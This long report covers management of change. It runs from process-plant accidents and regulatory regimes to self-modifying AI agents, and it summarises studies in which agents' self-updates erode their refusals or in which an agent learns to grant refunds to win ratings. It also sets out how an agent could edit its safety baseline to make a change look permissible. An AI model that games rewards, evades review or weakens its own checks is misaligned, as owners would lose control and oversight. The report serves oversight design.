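Failures in management of change were the sixth most common category of cause in *The Contribution of Management of Change to Process Safety Accident* (2017). Piong, Chin and colleagues collected more than a thousand accidents from databases in the United States, Europe and Japan, covering 1990 to 2015, and analysed the 630 that involved some failure of process safety management. Most of these accidents had more than one cause, and management of change accounted for 149 of the 1,633 causes (9.1%). Hazard analysis (17.7%) and operating procedures (17.6%) ranked first and second.

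They then divided the 149 by type of change.

| Type of change | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested improvement | 68 | 45.6% | Altering equipment to raise production |
| Response to a breakdown | 46 | 30.9% | Replacing a badly corroded pipe |
| Temporary | 15 | 10.1% | Bypassing a safety device during a repair |
| Administrative | 12 | 8.1% | Rewriting an operating procedure |
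| Organisational | 8 | 5.4% | Reducing the workforce |

Plants may make fewer temporary changes than requested ones, or record them less often, so this table doesn't show that temporary changes are safer. The categories also overlap. Piong and colleagues use Flixborough as their example of a temporary change, but the change there was just as much a response to a breakdown.

The same study cites a far more alarming figure, that 80% of all large-scale incidents trace back to a failure in management of change. Its source is *Why Sometimes May be Neglected Management of Change?* (Gambetti, Casalli and Chisari, 2013), which says only that "a study determined" the figure, without naming the study. A conference paper in its reference list, Almowalad's *Management of Change* (2012), opens with nearly the same remarks on accident investigations, so the 80% may have come from there. The figure deserves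 very little weight unless someone can produce the study behind it, with its list of incidents and its definition of a failure.

The gap between 9.1% and 80% exists partly because the first is a share of causes and the second is a share of accidents. If no accident appears twice among the 149, then about 24% of the 630 accidents involved a badly managed change. The more causes an investigator lists for each accident, the smaller each cause's share becomes. *Causes of Process Safety Incidents*, a note from the safety consultancy Primatech, summarises a study of 68 CSB-investigated accidents with an average of five issues each. At that average, a problem present in half of the accidents would make up only 10% of the issues.

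The rest of the gap probably comes from what each source counts as an accident and as a failure to manage change. The 80% refers to large incidents only. Investigators might also classify the same mistake differently. If nobody analysed the hazards of a new pipe, one might record a failure of hazard analysis and another a failure to manage change. In the study that Primatech summarises, the most frequent issue appeared in only 64% of the accidents, so "process changes", one of the issues on its list, cannot have reached 80%. Abnormal or non-routine work was a separate issue, and among the most frequent. Counting it as change, as the CSB's bulletin suggests, would give a higher total.

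None of these figures gives the probability that an unreviewed change will cause harm. That would be

$$\text{risk per unreviewed change} = \frac{\text{unreviewed changes that caused harm}}{\text{all unreviewed changes}}.$$

Accident databases record some of the badly managed changes that caused harm, but none of these sources records how many badly managed changes there were in total, because nobody investigates a change that skipped review and did no harm. If the 149 failures came from 10,000 badly managed changes, the risk was about 1.5% per change. If they came from 10 million, it was about 0.0015%. Clarke (2019), in *Common Failures in Management of Change*, suggests that the total is not small. An insurance engineer who had visited plants for nearly 25 years, he doubts that he sees any part of process safety management abused more often, except perhaps work permits.

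Gambetti and colleagues mention another study, again unnamed, in which every 1,000 work orders included 50 to 100 changes that needed the procedure, of which 5 to 10 were potentially high risk. These figures give some idea of how much reviewing a plant has to do, but they don't show how many changes avoided review or what became of them. Gambetti and colleagues suggest that companies track the ratio of undocumented to documented changes and the percentage of work orders wrongly labelled as replacements in kind, but they don't report either number for any plant.

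The owner of an agent could do better with little effort. The harness can record every self-update, including those that took effect without review, so the owner would at least know how many there were. Counting the harmful ones would remain difficult, since someone would have to identify them and some harm takes months to appear.

### A content file and a prompt

Software companies have long had procedures for reviewing changes to code. Two incidents show how a change can cause damage when a company checks it less strictly because it isn't code, or when someone bypasses the review.

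CrowdStrike sells a security program, the Falcon sensor, that runs in the Windows kernel, where a fault can crash the whole computer. In 2024 the company had two ways of changing what the sensor did. It tested new versions of the code extensively and released them in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Content files, which tell the existing code what suspicious behaviour to look for, went out much faster. CrowdStrike checked each file with an automated validator, then sent it to customers without staging the release.

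On 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike explained the fault in its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The file's format allowed for 21 values, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the sensor never had to read it. The new file was the first to require a comparison there, so the sensor tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. The validator had passed the file because it was written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

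CrowdStrike treated the file much as a plant treats a replacement in kind, because a program had checked that it fitted a specification. But the specification didn't match the sensor. This is a serious problem for automatic self-updates, which would depend on the same kind of check. If whoever writes an envelope has misunderstood the component, the gate will approve a harmful change every time, and quickly. Running the real sensor with the new file on a few computers would have exposed the fault, and so would a staged release, which CrowdStrike later introduced for content files.

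CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many computers that had already crashed couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one by one.

The second incident involved a change to a few lines of text in the prompt for Grok, xAI's chatbot, which also answers users' posts on the social network X. The prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives with every request. On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects. In a statement on X the next day, xAI said that someone had modified the prompt without authorisation so that Grok would give a specific response on a political topic. According to xAI, whoever made the change circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. The company promised further checks to prevent employees from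 modifying the prompt without review, and it began to publish the prompts.

The only account of how this happened is xAI's own, and it doesn't name the person responsible. But the incident shows how much one edit to an agent's instructions can change its public behavior within hours. Unlike Nypro at Flixborough, which had no adequate procedure, xAI had one that an employee could get around. A system that blocks unapproved prompts from loading is a stronger protection than telling people to submit their changes for review.

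### Recurring patterns

Each of these cases was recorded because it went wrong. The same features may be just as common among changes that did no harm, so they can't be used to predict an accident. They are more useful as a guide to what a review procedure has to handle.

Often nobody recognised that there was a change to review. At Flixborough the change was water on the outside of a reactor, and at Anacortes it was a different way of emptying a drum. The Joint Research Centre's *Management of Change* (2017), which advises safety inspectors in the European Union, calls the failure to identify a safety-relevant change a primary cause of many accidents. Such failures should be easier to prevent in an agent than in a plant, because a program can list every difference between the agent's files before and after each task, without relying on the agent to report its changes. The list would not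 show when an unchanged habit had become unsafe, like the technicians' way of releasing pressure, so a reviewer would still have to ask what else depends on the part that changed.

Sometimes people do recognise the change but think of it as temporary. The bypass was meant to stay only until reactor 5 was repaired, and Mundy notes that the Bhopal disaster of 1984 also involved a temporary hose. A time limit shortens a plant's exposure to a danger, but a temporary pipe has to withstand the same pressure as a permanent one from its first day. The Court therefore recommended designing, building, testing and maintaining any modification to the same standards as the original plant. To stop temporary changes from lasting indefinitely, the Joint Research Centre adds a fixed number of extensions, after which the plant must either restore the original condition or document the change as permanent.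 An agent's temporary notes could follow the same rule, with the gate counting the extensions.

The Court found that the wish to restart had kept people at Nypro from seeing that there was a danger at all, and it was satisfied that none of them knowingly put production ahead of safety. In the accidents that Piong and colleagues studied, the main problems with changes made after a breakdown were shortage of time and pressure to resume operation, and people simplified the risk assessment to save time. Something similar can happen with an agent even if it feels no pressure. If its harness rewards it for finishing tasks, it may propose the change that removes an obstacle soonest, and the reasons it gives are likely to be about the task. A change should therefore have to meet the same standard even when the agent's current job makes it urgent.

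A lack of expertise is particularly hard to deal with because the people who lack it may not know they need help. Nypro's works engineer had left early in 1974 and the post was still vacant. His stand-in had trained in electrical engineering, and the senior managers were chemical engineers. According to the Court, none of them could recognise that the bypass posed an engineering problem, let alone solve it. They could have telephoned J. F. Hughes, a mechanical engineer at another company, but nobody did. He told the inquiry that he would have insisted on inspecting the other reactors first. That would have kept the plant shut for several days, and the Court thought, though it could not be certain, that someone would have spotted at least some of the faults in the pipe during that time. An agent that had to decide for itself when a self-update needed expert review would be in the same position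 as those managers. It would be safer for the owner to list beforehand which types of change need review.

The delay before the failure may be the pattern that matters most for agents. The bypass ran for two months and CrowdStrike's faulty code for almost five, and both changes looked sound because nothing had gone wrong. But the conditions that would expose the faults had not yet occurred. The bypass had never been so hot at such a high pressure, and no content file had used the 21st value. A trial period for a self-update therefore needs to include or simulate the conditions that might break the update. If the warehouse agent starts to hold less spare stock in February, a month without shortages is little evidence that it will have enough in December.

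## Where do regulators let a change proceed without prior approval?

OSHA's exemption covers only a part that meets its existing specification. Some other regulators let a company change the design without prior approval, if the change stays within limits they define more exactly. The clearest cases are nuclear plants in the United States, medical devices that use AI, and high-risk AI systems in the European Union.

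One self-update will serve to compare them. Suppose the warehouse agent gives each supplier a speed rating $q$ and a cheapness rating $p$, both from 0 to 10, and orders from the supplier with the highest score

$$s = wq + (1-w)p.$$

The weight $w$ is 0.2, so price counts most. After several late deliveries, the agent proposes a new ranking rule with $w = 0.8$. The score of a fast, expensive supplier ($q = 9$, $p = 4$) would rise from 5.0 to 8.0. It would overtake a slower, cheaper supplier ($q = 5$, $p = 8$), whose score would fall from 7.4 to 5.6. Under the new rule, the fast supplier would have received 60% of last quarter's orders instead of 15%.

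### Eight questions for a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each nuclear plant on the basis of a *final safety analysis report*, which describes the plant, the accidents that might happen there and the calculations showing that its safety systems would handle them. Under the rule 10 CFR 50.59, the licence holder may change the plant or its procedures without a licence amendment if the change meets two conditions. It must not require altering the technical specifications, which are part of the licence, and the answer to each of eight questions must be no. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online text of the rule, sets out the questions in legal language. In plain words, they are as follows.

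| Would the change... | New ranking rule |
|---|---|
| 1. make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent? | No, late deliveries should become rarer |
| 2. make safety equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction? | No, the script does the same sum with a different weight |
| 3. make an accident in the report more than minimally more harmful? | Yes, when the fast supplier is late, four times as many orders are late |
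| 4. make a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more harmful? | Yes, a supplier with a false speed rating would win many more orders |
| 5. make possible a type of accident that the report does not cover? | Yes, if one supplier closed, most of the shelves could empty at once |
| 6. make possible a malfunction with a result that the report does not cover? | No, an error would still send orders to the wrong supplier |
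| 7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material? | No, the $5,000 ceiling on an order stays |
| 8. depart from the report's methods of calculating safety? | No, unless the agent also redefines "late" |

If the answer to any question is yes, the company must get a license amendment from the NRC before making the change. Benefits elsewhere do not offset a yes, so the new ranking rule would need approval even though it reduces late deliveries. The NRC may still grant the amendment.

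The first four questions compare the change with something already in the report. They can't detect an accident that the report leaves out, because such an accident has no earlier frequency or severity to compare with. Questions 5 and 6 cover these accidents, and they don't allow even a "minimal" amount of the new danger. At Flixborough, a question about likelihood might have led only to a leak test, whereas asking whether the bypass could fail in a new way might have drawn attention to its bends. That question only helps if the person answering it knows enough, and the managers at Nypro might well have answered no.

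Question 8 addresses Lonkar's concern that an agent's change can alter the evidence used to judge it. A plant may alter an element of its evaluation method if the results are conservative or essentially the same. It may switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved it for the same use. Without a similar rule, the warehouse agent could report fewer late deliveries by counting an order as late only after a week.

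If a change does reach the NRC, a related rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Issuance of amendment*, repeats the test for new kinds of accident. It also commits the NRC to being "particularly sensitive" to irreversible consequences. For an agent, these would include orders that the owner can't cancel.

The company must keep a written evaluation of why each change did not need a licence amendment. It must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of changes to procedures for five years. At least every 24 months, it must send the NRC a brief description of each change and a summary of its evaluation, so the NRC often sees changes long after they have taken effect.

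The rule treats the safety report, its baseline, as already including the changes that the company has made under the rule, so a series of minimal increases could add up. If a 5% rise in the frequency of an accident counted as minimal, twenty such changes would multiply the frequency by $1.05^{20} \approx 2.7$. The fixed limits in the licence and the regular reports to the NRC provide some protection against this. An agent might make twenty changes in a day, so its owner could also compare each one with a *reference version*, a fixed earlier version of the agent.

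### Approving a class of changes in advance

The eight questions apply once somebody has a particular change in mind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices seek approval earlier, for changes they expect to make. They describe these changes in a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews as part of the application to sell the device. According to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a separate authorisation for each significant one.

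The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. Suppose a company sells software that marks possible fractures on X-rays. It might write:

- **Planned modifications:** retrain the model on images from two more makes of X-ray machine.
- **Protocol for developing, testing and releasing them:** test the new model on 2,000 images that it has never seen, and release it only if it finds at least as many fractures as the authorised version, with no more false alarms.
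- **Impact assessment:** the new images come mostly from adults, so the model might get worse at finding fractures in children. The test must therefore report children's results separately.

If the retrained model passes, the company can release it. If it fails, or if the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, the plan does not cover the change. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance explains when a modification still requires a new submission and includes a flowchart for deciding.

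This arrangement can cover changes that an envelope can't, since nobody could list the acceptable weights of a model that reads X-rays. A plan instead specifies a set $M$ of permitted kinds of modification and a test $T$. A modification $m$ may go ahead if

$$m \in M \quad \text{and} \quad m \text{ passes } T.$$

Both conditions matter because, if the company only had to pass the test, it could make any change that scored well, including one whose dangers the test was not designed to find.

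The warehouse owner could write a similar plan for the ranking rule. The agent may change $w$ but may not add new kinds of information, such as online reviews. The gate must replay the past year's orders, including December, and then replay them again with each supplier closed in turn. No supplier may receive more than 30% of the orders, and total costs may not rise by more than 2%. In the impact assessment, the owner would explain that these limits exist because the warehouse could come to depend on one supplier.

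The agent's proposal of $w = 0.8$ would probably fail, because it would give one supplier 60% of last quarter's orders. A smaller increase might pass and take effect without anyone reading it. A fixed range for $w$ would be less reliable, because each supplier's share also depends on its prices and delivery times, so a safe weight could become risky within months.

Writing a plan takes longer than reviewing a single change, so plans are worthwhile only for changes that recur. If the owner spent eight hours on this plan and an ordinary review took ten minutes, the plan would start saving time after 48 proposals.

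### Changes that a provider foresees under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes its strictest requirements on *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The company that provides such a system must first carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight, and must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains the definition in Article 3(23). A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and the change either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

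Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after it goes on sale is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation (European Commission, *Article 43*). The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which seems to fit an agent that edits its own ranking rule. The Commission's answers to common questions also confirm that the Act's rules for AI systems apply to agents.

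This resembles the FDA's approach, but with less outside scrutiny. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and in seven of them the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an independent body. The provider therefore decides both which changes the system may later make and whether a given change is one of them. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad definition could avoid a lot of reassessment, but its safety depends on how well the provider has analyzed everything it allows.

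The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. It neither changed nor postponed Article 43(4), but that article has little practical effect until there are requirements to assess a system against. Systems already on the market by those dates generally come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, which gives their owners a reason to avoid such changes.

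A stock-ordering agent is probably not high-risk, but the new ranking rule is still a useful test case. The agent's purpose is still to order stock. If the provider had assessed every weight from 0 to 1 and documented that range, the change would not be substantial. If the documentation didn't mention the weight, someone would have to decide whether depending on one supplier made the system less robust and so affected compliance.

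CERRE discusses a very similar case. A company's personnel department uses the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights in a system that ranks job applicants, and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist. This doesn't change the code or training data, but it may change the system's risks. CERRE treats the case as ambiguous and proposes that official guidelines list changes that count and changes that don't. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026.

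Even a change that the provider foresaw can cause problems in other systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to monitor patients afterwards. The second sets looser alarms for patients whom the first rates as low-risk. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, which makes it more accurate but slightly changes what its ratings mean. The second system, which nobody has modified, may then miss patients who are getting worse. In the warehouse, the script that calculates spare stock might similarly depend on the ranking rule.

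Users may still need to be told about a change that needs no approval. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) worry that users who have learned how a system behaves will keep relying on that knowledge after the system changes. Suppose the purchasing staff know that the agent uses the expensive supplier only when cheaper ones have run out. After the ranking changes, they may see its orders and wrongly conclude that there is a shortage. Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users about permitted changes only when these are large enough to affect how they use the system, since a notice about every update would overwhelm them.

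### A gap for agents in American banks

In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced the long-standing official guidance for American banks on managing the risks of statistical models, such as those that score loan applicants. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, says the new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. The agencies said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

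Leaving agents out does not exempt them from other banking law, but banks can't look to this guidance for a rule on which self-updates need approval. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, proposes such a rule for agents that help with credit decisions. The model's weights would stay fixed, and the agent could change only its harness. Each change would have to come from a set of permitted edits and pass a fixed test. The provider could describe the edits and the test in its technical documentation, which would make the changes "pre-determined" under Article 43(4). This is a plausible reading of the Act, and Akhtyamov has tried out the test in a simulation, but no regulator has reviewed the proposal.

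### How the rules compare

| | 10 CFR 50.59 | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies the change | The company that runs the plant | The manufacturer, using a plan that the FDA has reviewed | The provider, usually with no outside body |
| Baseline | The safety analysis report, including later changes | The authorised device and its plan | The first conformity assessment |
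| Record | A written evaluation of each change, and a report to the NRC at least every 24 months | The plan, in the application to sell the device | The permitted changes, in the technical documentation |
| New ranking rule | Needs approval | Proceeds if the plan covers it and it passes the tests | Depends on what the assessment foresaw |

The FDA's approach seems the most useful model for automatic self-updates because a program can check whether a change is of a permitted kind and run the tests. The NRC's questions are harder to automate. A program can calculate one supplier's share of the orders, but deciding whether an increase is "minimal" or an accident is of a new type takes judgement, so the questions would be more useful to a reviewer or to an owner writing a plan. The NRC's written evaluations are also worth copying for automatic changes, since a record of which tests each change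 passed would let the owner find out later why a harmful one got through.

All three approaches need a documented baseline, which many agents lack. CERRE points out that general-purpose AI systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change with. The warehouse owner could begin with a few pages covering the agent's purpose, the failures the owner has considered, the limits on the agent's actions and its test results. The document should also identify the version of the language model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, warn that an outside supplier may update a model without the system owner's control. The agent's behaviour might then change even though its files still matched the baseline.

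### Why the agent shouldn't screen itself

In each of these systems, the company that wants the change also decides whether it needs approval. Arguably, an agent should be able to do the same, since it has the details of its proposed change and could answer the NRC's eight questions in seconds.

A company is accountable for its decisions. At a nuclear plant, an inspector can read the written evaluation, question the people who prepared it and enforce the company's licence. The company can also have one engineer design a change and another screen it. But an agent that wrongly classifies its own change bears none of the consequences, and its explanation may be only a plausible justification for what it had already proposed.

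There is also less chance of catching a mistake. The probability that both the proposer and the screener overlook a danger is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{proposer misses}) \times P(\text{screener misses} \mid \text{proposer missed}).$$

Suppose the agent overlooks the danger of depending on one supplier in 10% of its proposals. If an independent reviewer would overlook it in 10% of those cases, 1% of all proposals pass with the danger unnoticed. If the agent reviews its own proposals using the same notes and assumptions, it might overlook the danger again in 90% of those cases, and 9% of all proposals would pass with the danger unnoticed. A second model could help, but less so if it relies on the same notes.

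An agent that could also edit the baseline could make almost any change look permissible. For example, it could add "dependence on a single supplier" to the list of failures the owner has considered, and the answer to question 5 would become no.

Under a plan like the FDA's, a named person approves the permitted changes and the tests, and is accountable for that decision. The gate then checks each proposal against the plan, so a person doesn't have to read every self-update. The agent can draft answers to the eight questions and attach the orders it replayed, but neither the gate nor the reviewer should accept the agent's answer of "no" without checking the evidence.

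## What happens when agents apply their own changes?

Any rule that lets an agent change itself without review depends on how such changes usually turn out. Two experiments and two deployments, published between September 2025 and October 2026, give some evidence. They differ in what checks a proposed change must pass before it takes effect: a replay of old tasks, no safety check, a set of checks on the form of the change, or review by a panel of language models.

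### Repairs that break something else

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a gate for agents that write their own rules. An automated evaluator scores the agent's progress as it works. When the scores stall or fall, the harness posts a notice, and the agent can examine what went wrong and write a rule to prevent it, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action". The agent cannot edit the evaluator, the gate or the stored sessions the gate uses for testing.

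To test a rule, the gate replays up to three sessions in which the agent failed in the same way, and up to two in which something had gone well, this time with the rule in force. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the change in session $i$'s score on measure $j$, where scores run from 0 to 1, and let $j^*$ be the measure that the rule is meant to improve. The gate keeps the rule if

$$\Delta_{ij^*} \ge 0.05 \ \text{ for at least one failed session } i, \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_{ij} > -0.05 \ \text{ for every } i \text{ and } j.$$

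Suppose the warehouse ran out of packing tape because a supplier never confirmed an order. The agent writes a rule to order from the next supplier if one hasn't confirmed by noon. When the gate replays that day, the agent's score for completing the task rises from 0.40 to 0.90. But when the gate replays a day with a supplier that always confirms in the afternoon, the agent buys everything twice and its score falls from 0.95 to 0.60. The gate rejects the rule because a gain on one day can't offset a loss on another, just as a good answer to one of the NRC's eight questions can't offset a bad answer to another.

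Tayebati and colleagues compared 16 matched pairs of runs, with and without the harness. They used four models and three families of benchmarks, which covered everyday apps, command-line work, and customer service for an airline and a shop. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, of which the gate kept 1,244. The gate decided on 803 of the proposed rules by replay, accepting 420 and rejecting 383. Of the rejected rules, 211 (55%) fixed the failure that had prompted them but harmed something that had worked. The other 172 didn't fix the failure.

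The 211 rules make up 55% of rejections, 26% of the rules that replay settled, and 9% of all proposals. None of these percentages is the true rate at which repairs do harm. That rate could be higher, because the gate checked for damage in very few sessions and didn't pick the ones most likely to show it. It could also be lower, because an agent's scores vary from run to run and a drop of 0.05 may be chance, though statistical tests can reduce this problem. But a gate that checked only whether each repair worked would have accepted all 211.

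When the gate could not replay a task, it left the rule in force for three more sessions and kept it if the failure stopped or became rarer. This trial did not check whether the rule caused harm elsewhere, and the unproven rule affected the agent's work while the trial ran. On the command-line benchmark, where this trial was the gate's only test, the gate rejected no rules.

Rules that passed individual checks could still do harm together. In one set of app tasks, the agent with the harness began 0.017 ahead of the unmodified agent and ended 0.016 behind, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have conflicted, or their number may have distracted the model. The harness had a second check that replayed stored sessions against the whole set of rules, but it reacted only when a single session dropped by at least 0.05, so it missed a small decline spread over many tasks. The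 decline was visible only because the unmodified agent was doing the same tasks alongside and so served as a reference.

Agents scored higher on task completion with the harness in all 16 pairs, but the difference was statistically clear in only two. The study has no group of agents that kept every rule they wrote, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the gate. Running the agent with the harness cost 72% more than running it alone and took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

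### Changes to the model, memory, tools and workflow

In that study, the changes were short texts and the harm was poorer work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of change and their effects on safety. The table gives one result for each part of the agent that changed. "Refusals" means the share of requests the agent turned down, out of 160 requests to write malicious programs.

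| Part | What happened to it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A small coding model trained itself on problems that it had made up | Refusals fell from 31.3% to 0.6% |
| Memory | A coding agent stored strategies from three rounds of software repairs | Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Tools | Agents wrote a tool for one task, then reused it in a riskier one | 65.5% of runs were unsafe, averaged over eight models and 25 cases |
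| Workflow | An optimiser rearranged a coding agent's steps to raise its test scores | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

The changes to the model, memory and workflow all came from ordinary programming tasks, with no attacker involved. The model's result is unusually sharp, but on a general set of harmful requests, the same model's rate of safe answers fell only from 70.5% to 63.5%.

The new workflow generated three answers independently and then chose the best. But the selection step tended to favour detail, and when the request was for a malicious program, the most detailed answer was often the most harmful. A reviewer who read the workflow without running it on such requests would probably have seen nothing wrong.

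A flaw in the tool itself caused about half of the unsafe runs involving tools. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a check that the second task needed. Reviewing tools when the agent writes them would catch only the flawed ones. The 65.5% is also not a before-and-after comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the danger came from keeping the tool.

In a memory test closer to ordinary business, Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that kept records of its past cases, and they tested it every 10 rounds. It behaved steadily for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. By round 60 its safety score had fallen sharply. The warehouse agent might similarly learn from one grateful email that the purchasing staff like large orders.

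When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

Many of the models in that study are well over a year old, but later work on newer models suggests the same pattern. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models a memory built only from harmless tasks. Every model then carried out more harmful requests on all three benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate, for example, rose from 17% to 23% on a web browsing test. Replacing the memories with ordinary instructions of the same length kept the rates close to their original levels, so longer prompts were not the cause. The more likely explanation is that the memories described how to complete tasks but never when to stop. Adding records of refusals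 reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse some harmless requests.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the 2025 study for comparing agents before and after in aggregate, without tracing failures to particular updates. It paired each self-changing personal assistant with an otherwise identical one that couldn't change. The self-changing assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and their partners failed none. This gap exaggerates the effect, because an automated search had looked for tests that the unchanging assistant would pass and the self-changing one would fail. Across all the tests the search tried, the self-changing assistants failed 32% and their partners 24%, but the search had revised some of those tests to provoke failures.

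The same updates were useful. In the 720 tests, the self-changing assistants completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for their partners. One assistant wrote a tool that hid private details only if the user requested it, whereas previously they had been hidden by default. Such a tool can work perfectly on the task it was written for but leak information on the next one.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) found that harmful habits could also survive in saved skills. All 21 tested combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 later caused harm in a fresh session of harmless tasks. The agents had learned partly from deliberately malicious tasks, so this is evidence more about attacks than about honest mistakes.

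### A trading agent with and without approval

A benchmark can't show how a person and an agent share the work over several weeks. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a trading agent that has run since August 2026 at live market prices, without real money. Each of its strategies is a file with four parts: a thesis (the reason for holding the shares), rules for buying and selling, an authorisation level that determines whether trades need the operator's approval, and a status that determines whether the system monitors the strategy.

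Every night the agent reviews the day and may propose changes to a thesis or its rules. It can tighten a limit on losses, for example, but it can't change the authorisation or the status, so it can't give itself permission to trade alone or switch off monitoring. It also can't change the limits on the size and number of trades. Before any revision takes effect, code checks that the file hasn't changed since the agent drafted the revision, that the version number goes up and that only the permitted parts differ.

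From 11 to 27 August, every proposal from the nightly review also waited for the operator. The operator approved four of the six proposals and vetoed two. The median wait was 8.8 hours, and the longest, over a weekend, was more than three days.

The first of the approved changes repaired a serious fault. A rule allowed the agent to buy more of a share while its holding was "below 12", meaning 12% of the portfolio. But the system measured holdings as fractions, so the limit was 1,200% and could never apply. The agent noticed the mismatch and proposed correcting the units. Reviewers of self-updates will often have to decide whether to delay an improvement like this.

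Both vetoed proposals were to buy shares after their price had risen. They passed every check and came with coherent reasons. The operator rejected them, believing that the semiconductor industry moves in cycles and prices would come back down. Zhang and Li don't report the account's returns, so readers can't tell whether the operator was right. The vetoes show that a person may bring a view the agent lacks, which is useful only if the view is sound.

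On the evening of 27 August the operator let revisions from the nightly review take effect as soon as they passed the code checks. Over the next five weeks 56 revisions did so, each within about two minutes, and the checks rejected none. Changes proposed in chats with the operator still needed approval. The operator approved 53 of these 57 proposals and rejected one, and newer drafts replaced the other three. The nightly revisions would have needed approval again if the account had fallen too far from its peak, but it never did, so this safeguard remains untested.

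The agent also made more proposals after approval became automatic. A second account, which mirrored the operator's real holdings but couldn't trade, was added in September and produced 24 of the 56 revisions. But the rate on the first account also rose, from about two a week to about six. Perhaps the market had moved and the agent had more strategies to maintain, so the switch may not be the cause. An owner who plans a reviewer's workload from a trial period should still allow for an increase.

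The comparison between the two periods is weak in other ways. The same person ran the system, judged its proposals and co-wrote the study. That person recorded the reasons for the vetoes some weeks later. The periods came one after the other, in different markets. With savings at stake, the operator might have been more careful, or more inclined to interfere. So Zhang and Li don't claim that either arrangement was safer.

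### An agent that rewrites its own code

AllPath's agent could edit only its trading strategies. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can rewrite most of its own harness, including its tools, prompts and controlling code. The owner sets one of three modes. In *light* mode the agent can't edit its own code. *Advanced* mode allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent, and *pro* mode allows edits to those files too, subject to review.

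Some limits apply in every mode. The agent can't delete or demote the first five principles of its written constitution. These principles require changes to go through review and leave the operator with the final power to shut down, roll back or replace the agent. The program that supervises the agent handles the operator's stop command before the agent sees it, and the agent can't raise its own spending limit.

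Before the agent can adopt a change, the harness runs automatic checks and calculates a *fingerprint*, a short code that depends on the exact text of the change. A panel of language models then reviews the change, and the harness calculates the fingerprint again. If the fingerprint has changed, the approval is void. This would prevent the mistake at CONDEA Vista, where the night shift carried out a different plan from the one experts had analysed.

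The longest-running public example, Hope, started in February 2026. By 6 August it had run for 161 days, talked with about 3,600 people and adopted 1,085 changes to its own code, nearly seven a day. The agent itself wrote 94.2% of them. People could suggest improvements, but the agent chose which to pursue. In one case, users noticed that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice, and the agent found the cause and added a check for duplicates.

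The reviewers considered 1,522 attempted changes, and their "recent" block rate was 63.5%. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't define "recent". At that rate, only about 556 of the 1,522 attempts would have passed, yet the agent wrote about 1,022 of the adopted changes. Either the reviewers blocked a much smaller share of attempts earlier, or the two counts cover different sets of changes. A high block rate is also hard to interpret because an agent may resubmit the same change several times until it passes.

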